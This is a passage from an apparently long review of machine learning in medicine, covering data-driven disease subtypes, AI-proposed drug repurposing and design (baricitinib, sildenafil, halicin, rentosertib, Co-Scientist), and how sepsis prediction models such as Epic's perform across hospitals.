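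In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) compared the groups with simpler measurements. They repeated the clustering in ADOPT, a trial that randomly assigned 4,351 people to one of three diabetes drugs. The groups were fairly stable, with average Jaccard coefficients of 0.69 to 0.82 over 2,000 resamples. But the groups explained 8% of the variation in how fast blood sugar control worsened, while age at diagnosis alone explained 9%.

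Ranking patients by their group's risk of kidney disease scored 0.58 on a measure similar to the AUROC, while ranking them by kidney function at the start of the trial scored 0.90. The comparison favours kidney function, because the researchers defined kidney disease as kidney function falling below a fixed level. Still, after adjusting for starting kidney function, they found no evidence that the groups differed in risk.

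The groups did respond differently to the drugs. Thiazolidinediones worked particularly well in the insulin-resistant group and sulfonylureas in the age-related group. Using a second trial, of 4,447 people, Dennis and colleagues then found that a model based on sex, age, body mass index and haemoglobin A1c was a better way to choose a drug than the groups were.

A Swedish trial has since tested newer drugs in two of the groups. Researchers randomly assigned 239 people with features of insulin-deficient or insulin-resistant diabetes to semaglutide or dapagliflozin. Semaglutide lowered haemoglobin A1c by 8.6 mmol/mol more than dapagliflozin in the insulin-deficient group and 7.8 mmol/mol more in the insulin-resistant group. Knowing a patient's group would therefore not have changed the choice of drug.

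### Depression

Drysdale and colleagues (2017) looked for subtypes of depression, which they called biotypes, in brain scans. Functional MRI shows which parts of the brain tend to be active at the same time in a resting person, giving thousands of "connections" per patient. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible:

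$$\max_{a,b} \; \text{corr}(Xa, Yb)$$

Here $X$ contains the connections, $Y$ the symptoms, and $a$ and $b$ the weights. Clustering patients on the resulting sums gave four biotypes, which seemed to predict who would respond to transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain.

This method can find a strong correlation in noise, as happened with the random columns described earlier. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (Dinga and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression or anxiety. The study also found very high correlations and three clusters, but neither result was statistically significant when compared with what the whole procedure would produce by chance. This shows that strong correlations and neat clusters are weak evidence for the original biotypes. It doesn't prove those biotypes were false, because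 Dinga's patients were more varied than Drysdale's.

Later studies have not agreed on how many subtypes of depression there are. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, from 2026, reports three subtypes in two datasets and mentions another study that found two subtypes. A 2024 study, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, used theory to choose a few brain circuits in advance instead of searching thousands of connections. Patients in one of its biotypes responded better to behavioural therapy, and those in another responded better to the antidepressant venlafaxine. The researchers urge caution because nobody has yet repeated the result.

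### Acute respiratory distress syndrome

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is severe lung failure that can follow pneumonia, sepsis or injury. In 2014 Calfee and colleagues applied latent class analysis to clinical and blood data from two trials of ventilator settings. They found a "hyperinflammatory" class of patients, with high levels of inflammatory proteins and more organ failure, and a "hypoinflammatory" class. *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that 44% of the hyperinflammatory class and 23% of the hypoinflammatory class died within 90 days in one trial, compared with 51% and 19% in the other.

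Separate analyses of five trials found the same two classes. *Latent Class Analysis-Derived Subphenotypes are Generalizable to Observational Cohorts* then found them in two groups of ordinary intensive care patients, one of 624 and one of 335. The hyperinflammatory class made up 26% of one group and 37% of the other.

The classes may not be specific to ARDS, or even to the lungs. *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, a review from October 2026, notes that they also occur in people on ventilators for other reasons. When researchers classified patients by proteins in lung fluid instead of blood, the results did not match.

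Until recently, doctors could not use the classes at the bedside, because a latent class model uses values standardised against a whole population and the laboratory tests took too long. In *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)*, Reddy, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression with only three measurements: two inflammatory proteins and bicarbonate, which falls as the blood becomes more acidic. A benchtop machine measured the proteins in about an hour. Randox, which makes the machine, helped fund the study.

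Of the 490 patients classified, 18% were hyperinflammatory. Within 60 days, 51% of this group died, compared with 28% of the others. Their odds of death were still 2.3 times as high (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0) after adjustment for age, sex, hospital, oxygen levels and a general severity score, so the classes help predict death even when overall severity is known. By the usual measures, the two groups' lungs were equally impaired.

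Reanalyses of old trials suggest that the classes respond differently to fluids, simvastatin and ventilator pressure. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* reports that in one reanalysis, higher pressure between breaths seemed to help hyperinflammatory patients and possibly harmed the others. Researchers made all these comparisons after the trials had ended, which makes chance findings more likely.

### Trials that assign treatment by subtype

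PANTHER is designed to test the ARDS classes directly. Doctors classify each patient and randomly assign simvastatin, baricitinib (an anti-inflammatory drug) or usual care. Each class has its own usual-care group, so the trial can compare a drug's effect between classes. According to ISRCTN's *Precision medicine Adaptive Network platform Trial in Hypoxaemic acutE respiratory failuRe* (2025), it enrolled its first patient in November 2025, aims to recruit 1,563 and will continue until May 2029. It has no results yet. If 18% of its patients are hyperinflammatory, as in PHIND, each of the three groups will have only about 94 of them, which may be too few to detect anything but a large difference.

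The sepsis trial ImmunoSep grouped patients by cut-offs on two immune markers instead of by clusters. *Precision Immunotherapy to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (Giamarellos-Bourboulis, Kotsaki and Kotsamidi, 2025) reports that patients with very high ferritin, a sign of an overactive immune response, received anakinra to calm it. Patients with signs of a suppressed response received interferon gamma to stimulate it. Among the 276 patients, organ function improved by the target amount in 35.1% of those treated and 17.9% of those on placebo. Deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly.

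No patient in ImmunoSep received the drug meant for the other group, so the trial doesn't show that the benefit came from matching drugs to patients. More than half of the patients screened fitted neither group, according to CHEST Physician's *precision immunotherapy for sepsis improves early organ dysfunction study shows*.

*Searching simple biomarkers to phenotype type 2 diabetic patients*, a trial listed in CTIS, has been recruiting since July 2025. It will compare dapagliflozin with semaglutide tablets in 148 people, grouped by whether their main problem is insulin resistance or low insulin production.

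| | Stable under resampling | Recovered in new cohorts | Better than a simple score | Different response to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Yes, in the original hospitals | Poorly in three European cities | Not for predicting death | In one of three old trials |
| Diabetes | Fairly | Yes, in 22 studies | No | Yes for some drugs, but simple measurements choose better |
| Depression | Doubtful | No agreed number of subtypes | Not established | Early claims only |
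| ARDS | Probably, since separate analyses agree | Yes, in trials and ordinary patients | Yes, for predicting death | In old trials; PANTHER is under way |

### Useful groups without natural boundaries

A subtype can be useful even if it is only a range on a continuous scale. Blood pressure has no natural gap between normal and high, but doctors diagnose high blood pressure because they have to decide whom to treat. A trial also needs a simple rule for whom to enrol.

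Clusters can also summarise patterns that a single severity score misses. When Seymour and colleagues divided patients into four equal groups by APACHE, a standard severity score, mortality varied about as much between those groups as between the clusters. But immune markers followed a different pattern across the severity groups, and changing the mix of those groups altered the simulated trial results less than changing the mix of clusters did. These differences are a reason to investigate the clusters' biology, although the clusters are an unreliable starting point because they were poorly reproduced in Europe.

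Grouping patients loses information. Everyone in a group gets the same prediction, including patients near the edge who resemble those in the next group. The diabetes results suggest that this loss matters, and a computer can use four measurements as easily as one label. A continuous model is therefore the better default for choosing an individual's treatment.

The ARDS classes already work partly this way. The PHIND model gives each patient a probability of being hyperinflammatory, and the researchers set the cutoff at 0.5. If PANTHER shows that a drug helps patients above the cutoff but not those below it, doctors will have a reason to use the classes even if there is no natural gap between them.

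## Treatments proposed by machine learning

Knowing which patients differ from each other helps only if suitable treatments exist. Machine learning can also suggest the treatment, usually a drug. Researchers do this in three main ways.

| Route | What goes in | Basis for ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking published facts | Databases and papers on drugs, proteins and diseases | How well a drug's known effects fit the disease process | Baricitinib |
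| Comparing outcomes in records | Prescriptions and later diagnoses of millions of people | How much less often people on the drug develop the disease | Sildenafil |
| Screening or designing molecules | Chemical structures with laboratory results, or the shape of a protein | Predicted effect on a bacterium or protein | Halicin and rentosertib |

The first two routes usually lead to drugs that doctors already prescribe for other conditions. The safe doses of these drugs are known, so a trial can start within weeks.

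### Baricitinib for covid-19

In January 2020 the London company BenevolentAI searched for an approved drug that might treat covid-19. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's method.

1. They started with the company's knowledge graph, a database of links such as "this drug inhibits that protein". Software that reads papers had supplied nearly 20% of the links, and it now added about 40,000 more from research on coronaviruses.
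2. They asked which human proteins had the most to do with the virus, added proteins that papers often mention alongside viral entry or inflammation, and looked for clusters of interacting proteins. One cluster of 31 helps cells to take in material from outside, which the virus might exploit to get in. Another, of 75, drives inflammation.
3. They asked for approved drugs that act on both clusters. The graph contained 16.
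4. They worked out which of the 16 would reach a high enough concentration in a patient.

The last step determined the result. The table shows three of the leading candidates and their effect on AAK1, a protein in the first cluster. The second column is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the AAK1 in a test tube. Drugs are usually weaker in living cells, so the third column is this concentration multiplied by the loss of potency that Smith and colleagues estimated.

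| Drug | Needed in a test tube | Needed in cells | Peak free level in blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | 13 nM | 26–66 nM | 68 nM |
| Sunitinib | 11 nM | 11–55 nM | 8 nM |
| Fedratinib | 35 nM | 1,000–3,500 nM | 170 nM |

Only baricitinib, an arthritis drug, reached the level needed. The search took 48 hours, and people who knew which questions to ask did much of the work using ordinary pharmacology.

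Doctors began giving baricitinib to patients, and the estimated benefit shrank as the studies got larger and better.

| Study | Patients | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Matched patients in Italy and Spain | 166 | 40–60% |
| ACTT-2, randomised | 1,033 | 35%, but the interval includes no effect |
| COV-BARRIER, randomised | 1,525 | 38% |
| RECOVERY, randomised | 8,156 | 13% |

In RECOVERY, 12% of patients assigned to baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those assigned to usual care. The trial's report, *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, also pools all nine trials of baricitinib and similar drugs. The drugs reduced deaths by 43% in the eight earlier trials combined and by 20% (95% interval 11% to 28%) in all nine. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference between RECOVERY and the earlier trials. The true reduction is probably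 closer to 13–20% than to 43%, because RECOVERY had more than twice as many deaths as the other eight trials combined. In May 2022, the FDA approved baricitinib for hospital patients with covid-19, according to *A Comprehensive Review on the Efficacy of Several Pharmacologic Agents*.

Baricitinib saves lives, but perhaps not by keeping the virus out of cells, which was the new idea behind proposing it for COVID-19. Doctors already knew that it reduces inflammation. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a review from September 2026, says experiments confirmed that the drug acts on AAK1 and related proteins. But *Two Years into the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that infected monkeys given baricitinib had less lung damage and just as much virus. The drug reduced viral replication in miniature livers grown from human cells, but not in two other kinds of cell.

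It is also one success among many proposals. Smith and colleagues mention another team whose knowledge graph produced 41 candidate drugs for covid-19. Of these, steroids worked and hydroxychloroquine generally didn't. As of 2021, Smith and colleagues knew of no randomised trials of the rest.

### Sildenafil for Alzheimer's disease

In 2021 Fang and colleagues proposed sildenafil, better known as Viagra, for Alzheimer's disease. They began with network medicine, which ranks drugs by how close their targets lie to the disease's proteins on a map of protein interactions. A common measure is

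$$d = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\,\min_{s \in S}\,\text{dist}(t, s), \qquad z = \frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $T$ is the set of proteins the drug acts on, $S$ the set linked to the disease, and dist the number of steps between two proteins. If a drug has two targets, one of them a disease protein and the other two steps from the nearest, $d$ is 1. Random sets of proteins supply the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With values of 1.8 and 0.4, $z$ would be −2, which is closer than nearly all random sets. A short distance doesn't show whether the drug would help or harm, since it says nothing about the direction of the effect.

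The team then analyzed insurance claims for 7.23 million older Americans. *PDE5 inhibitor drugs for use in dementia* reports that people who took sildenafil had about a 30% to 60% lower risk of Alzheimer's than people who took one of four other drugs: diltiazem, losartan, metformin or glimepiride. Sildenafil also reduced a harmful form of the protein tau in neurons grown from patients' cells.

US doctors wrote more than 3 million prescriptions for sildenafil in 2021, according to *Sildenafil and risk of Alzheimer disease*, so medical records include many people who took it. But a doctor and a patient chose each prescription, and their reasons can account for all of the difference in outcomes between people who took the drug and people who didn't.

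### How records mislead about treatment

Suppose a drug has no effect on dementia. Of 10,000 older men, half are healthy, with a 2% risk of dementia over the next few years, and half are frail, with a 10% risk. Healthy men are more likely to want the drug, so 20% of them take it, compared with 5% of the frail men.

| | Healthy men | Frail men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 1,000 (20 cases) | 250 (25 cases) | 1,250 (3.6% get dementia) |
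| Don't take it | 4,000 (80 cases) | 4,750 (475 cases) | 8,750 (6.3% get dementia) |

The drug seems to cut the risk of dementia by 43%, but this is due to confounding, because health affects both who takes the drug and who gets dementia. Researchers can correct for this by comparing healthy men with other healthy men, and frail men with other frail men. When there are dozens of such factors, they combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would get the drug, and compare people with similar scores. Fang and colleagues used this method.

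The correction works only for what the records contain. If they show frailty in just half of the frail men, the adjusted analysis will still show a 25% reduction from the useless drug. Insurance claims don't record whether a man is fit, sexually active or happily married. The disease can also affect who gets a prescription, because a man with early, undiagnosed Alzheimer's may stop asking for sildenafil.

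Counting time wrongly can also make a useless drug look protective. A study might follow people from the age of 65 and count anyone who ever fills a prescription as a user. Someone who first fills one at 68 can't have had a dementia diagnosis before then, or they would have been counted as a case among the non-users. If 1,000 such people are followed for another three years at a true rate of 2 cases per 100 person-years, about 60 will develop dementia. The correct rate is 60 divided by 3,000 person-years. Including the three years before the prescription, which epidemiologists call immortal time, raises the total to 6,000 person-years and halves the apparent rate.

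Searching through many drugs makes both problems worse. Among 2,300 approved drugs with no effect on a disease, about 58 would look significantly protective by chance at the usual 5% threshold. In data on millions of people, a small bias can add many more. Agencies that search records for harm from drugs and vaccines face the same difficulty.

### Imitating a trial

A better method, called target trial emulation, is to describe the randomised trial that would answer the question and then copy it as closely as the records allow. Researchers specify who could join and which treatments to compare. They start each patient's follow-up on the day the patient qualifies and starts one of the treatments, which avoids immortal time bias. Comparing two drugs for the same condition removes much of the confounding, since both groups saw a doctor about the same problem and accepted a prescription.

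Fang's comparison drugs treat high blood pressure or diabetes, which both raise the risk of dementia. Sildenafil could therefore look protective simply because the people taking the other drugs were more likely to get dementia. To compare more similar patients, Desai and colleagues (2022) studied US Medicare patients with pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which sildenafil also treats. They found no difference in dementia between patients who started sildenafil or a similar drug and those who started a different class of drug. In 2024 Adesuyan and colleagues studied British men with erectile dysfunction and found less Alzheimer's among those who received sildenafil or a similar drug, but the difference was smaller than in Fang's study.

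Neither result is conclusive. People with pulmonary hypertension are often seriously ill, and men who accept treatment for erectile dysfunction may still differ from men who don't. Imitating a trial doesn't balance unrecorded factors the way randomisation does.

The group that proposed sildenafil has since added a second database, covering 11.52 million older people, and more work on cells and mice (Li, Gohel and colleagues, *Sildenafil is a candidate drug for Alzheimer's disease*, January 2025). More records make an estimate more precise but don't reduce its bias. In a December 2025 abstract, Li and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how large any benefit would be and how the drug would produce it. Sildenafil remains a plausible candidate, but it needs a randomised trial.

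### Halicin, an antibiotic candidate

Screening has an advantage over both of these routes because a laboratory can test a prediction in days. Stokes and colleagues (2020) measured whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network to predict the result from chemical structure. They then used the network to score about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, and a separate collection of more than 107 million molecules. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, they chose which compounds to test based on predicted score, structure and availability. The network only had to make the short list much richer in antibiotics than a random selection, which it could do without being very accurate.

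The larger collection yielded eight antibacterial compounds. Halicin, the best-known find, came from the smaller one. Researchers had first studied it as a diabetes drug, according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence in Antibiotic Development*. It killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria and cured or reduced infections in mice. *In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that it worked poorly against resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. That 2024 study then tested halicin in infected worms, which gives only limited evidence of how it would work in patients.

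Using halicin as an antibiotic was new, and its overall structure is unlike that of existing antibiotics. But *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* points out that two old antibiotics, metronidazole and nitrofurantoin, have a nitro group on a five-membered ring, like halicin. A chemist might therefore have guessed that halicin was worth testing.

### Rentosertib, a drug for lung fibrosis

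Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The company Insilico Medicine used software to choose a protein to target in the disease and then to design a molecule against it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by company employees, describes both stages.

The software ranked candidate proteins using gene and protein data from patients' tissue, maps of protein interactions, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drugs can often block, and filtered for novelty. TNIK ranked first. Papers had already linked it to several processes that drive scarring, and inhibitors of it existed, but nobody had studied it as a target in this disease.

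The developers tested the ranking method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. This test measures how well the method predicts the industry's choices, but most of the industry's drugs for this disease have failed.

A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Chemists made the most promising ones and found that they blocked the enzyme, but the early versions dissolved poorly and the liver broke them down too fast. The chemists made further changes and arrived at rentosertib about 18 months after the search for a target began. The drug then went through a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

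The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Its main purpose was to test safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. It also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine reported that this rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

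Each group had only about 18 patients, so these averages are uncertain. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported the company's first announcement in November 2024, which put the fall on placebo at 62.3 mL. The estimated benefit over placebo therefore shrank from 161 to 119 mL between the announcement and the publication. In two patients, one of them on placebo, two measurements of lung capacity taken before treatment differed by more than 600 mL. An error of that size in one patient changes a group's average by more than 30 mL.

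In Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* (2025), Simon Cruwys, an outside pharmacologist, noted that rentosertib gave no extra benefit to patients already taking one of the two standard drugs. He also thought the company had relied on the same datasets and animal models as earlier failed efforts.

On September 9, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a larger trial of rentosertib. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in 320 patients across China for 52 weeks, according to Drug Target Review, and the main outcome is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity (Respiratory Therapy). Success would show that this drug works, but showing that software chooses targets better than people do would require comparing success rates across many drugs.

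### Ideas from language-model agents

Since 2025 researchers have also built systems in which several copies of a language model divide up the work of proposing a treatment. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe Google's version. Some agents search the literature and write hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, as in chess, under which

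$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of comparisons. Other agents then rewrite and combine the hypotheses, and the tournament continues.

Co-Scientist's ratings of its own ideas rose the longer it ran, but these ratings are not independent evidence that the ideas improved. Experts who ranked the output of four systems on 11 problems gave Co-Scientist the best average rank, 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

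Researchers asked Co-Scientist to find new uses for 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists picked five of its top 30 suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia. In laboratory tests, three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. These candidates already had evidence behind them. One, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit in a phase 2 trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease.

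The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Other researchers had already explored its target in this leukaemia, so only the choice of compound was new. The table gives the concentration that halved growth or survival in each type of cell.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
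| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |
| TK6 (not this leukaemia) | 180 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6. But in two of the four leukaemia lines, KIRA6 needed a higher concentration than in the comparison cells, so a dose that killed those cancers might harm healthy cells first. The researchers acknowledge that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients. In separate work, Co-Scientist suggested drug targets for liver scarring, and two drugs aimed at those targets reduced it in miniature livers. One was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug.

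Robin (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. For dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, it suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and chose ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use. The developers say nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. They also call it a "novel treatment", which goes beyond their laboratory evidence, because clearing more debris helps patients only if it slows sight loss.

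## Performance in new hospitals, with sepsis alerts as the main case

Prediction models carry over from one hospital to another less reliably than drugs do. Human biology is much the same across hospitals, but a model's accuracy depends on who the patients are, how staff measure them and when doctors order tests, all of which vary. Software that warns of sepsis is a well-documented example because hundreds of US hospitals use the same product.

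### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a change in patients, measurement or practice between a model's development and its use. The patients may be older or sicker, or a new machine may give higher readings. The relation between signs and outcome may also change, so that patients with the same test results face a different risk.

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 patients into three groups with predicted sepsis risks of 1%, 5% and 20%, and flags the 20% group. At the hospital that developed it, the groups contain 7,000, 2,000 and 1,000 patients, and the predicted risks exactly match the actual sepsis rates. The table compares this hospital with four others that each differ from it in one way.

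| Hospital | AUROC | Cases predicted | Cases observed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 370 | 370 | 20% |
| Sicker patients | 0.73 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 20% |
| Monitors that read too high | 0.79 | 520 | 370 | 12.5% |
| Warning signs with other causes | 0.73 | 370 | 250 | 8% |
| Half the risk in every group | 0.80 | 370 | 185 | 10% |

In the hospital with sicker patients, the groups contain 2,000, 4,000 and 4,000 people. Every predicted risk is still correct, but the AUROC falls because fewer patients are obviously well and easy to rank. The faulty monitors cause the model to put half of the 5% group into the 20% group, which adds false alarms. The fourth hospital might be a cancer centre, where chemotherapy can produce the same warning signs as sepsis, so only 8% of flagged patients have sepsis. In the last hospital, the AUROC hardly changes even though the model predicts twice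 as many cases as occur.

The AUROC can therefore fall even though the predictions remain accurate. It can also hold steady when they become inaccurate, as in *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis*. Researchers built a model for patients in primary care and tested it on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The AUROC was 0.80 for a simplified version and 0.84 for the full one, but 40–50% more patients had sepsis than the model predicted.

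Several kinds of shift often occur together. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect diabetes from eight facts, such as age and weight. The training data came from a US survey of 15,685 people that included physical examinations. When they tested the model on a telephone survey of 1,285,783 people, the AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.717.

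The people in the telephone survey were six years older on average than those in the first survey. About 76% counted as physically active, compared with 25% in the first survey, probably because the two surveys measured exercise differently. The label also changed, because the first survey used blood tests to find undiagnosed diabetes, while the telephone survey relied on people to report a doctor's diagnosis.

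Pall and colleagues report that the positive predictive value fell from 43.8% to 22.3%, but their figures for sensitivity, specificity and prevalence imply a smaller fall, from about 36% to 24%. The model also overestimated risk in the people with the highest scores. The researchers gave extra weight to people with diabetes during training, which tends to raise predicted risks everywhere, so dataset shift may not be the only reason for the overestimates.

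### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software and has about 41% of the US inpatient market. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, a form of logistic regression that gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model used about 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

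*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. An alert could most help patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and the model identified just 183 of them.

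Much of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis and its onset. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The Michigan definition also relied partly on billing, because some cases qualified through diagnosis codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ damage.

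Antibiotics were also one of the model's predictors, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays to measure how much the model depended on such information. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

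| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so by the last measure a flag was no more informative than choosing patients at random.

Early predictions are harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used no orders from doctors. When they counted only scores from before doctors acted, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that the lack of early data explains much of the Epic model's drop, and that its reliance on doctors' actions explains some of the rest.

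The method may also have lowered the model's measured performance, because it used only the highest score from each stay. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours, while the others typically stayed more than three days and had more chances to reach a high score.

An Epic spokesperson replied that hospitals using the model had reported faster treatment and fewer deaths, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This claim is about the model's effects rather than its accuracy.

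### Results across Epic's models

The first version's accuracy also varied within a single network of nine hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 at a hospital with a sepsis rate of 12% to 0.72 at two hospitals, one of which had a rate of 4%.

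*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined these results with the two Michigan studies and reviewed Epic's other models.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
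| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The external average was lower for every model, but only slightly for the deterioration model. The reviewers estimated that more than 93% of the variation in each model's results reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance. An average is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will perform at any one hospital.

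The evidence on sepsis is also narrower than it seems. All 11 sites in the sepsis analysis were in Michigan or the nine-hospital network, and the two Michigan studies covered overlapping dates, so some patients were probably counted twice. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies tested its first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients.

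### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released that model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, write that the model addressed earlier problems, including the use of antibiotics as a predictor. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

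Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits at four US health systems, immediately after each introduced it. All four had tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the score cutoff at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
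| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of visits without sepsis | 0.7 days | 1.0 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory would get more false alarms if it used Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

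These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic says the scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If Michigan counted them as missed, its sensitivity would be 42% instead of 60%.

Version 2 is better than version 1, but the rise in AUROC from 0.63 to between 0.82 and 0.92 overstates the improvement. The earlier Michigan study covered only patients admitted to hospital. The new study also included people who went home from the emergency department within hours, and most of them are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. On the visits in the new study, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%, and version 2 did better at every site.

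It also seems to depend less on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 across the sites. But their label required both a culture and antibiotics, so it left out any patient whose sepsis doctors never recognised.

### Counting hospital stays or individual predictions

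These AUROCs treat a whole hospital visit as one case. In practice, the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to respond to an alert without knowing what will happen next.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting in 31,951 stays at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. They ran version 2 silently and did not tune it to local patients. For the analysis by stay, they did the following:

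1. For each patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began.
2. For each of the other patients, they took the highest score from the entire stay.
3. They calculated the AUROC from these scores, one per stay.

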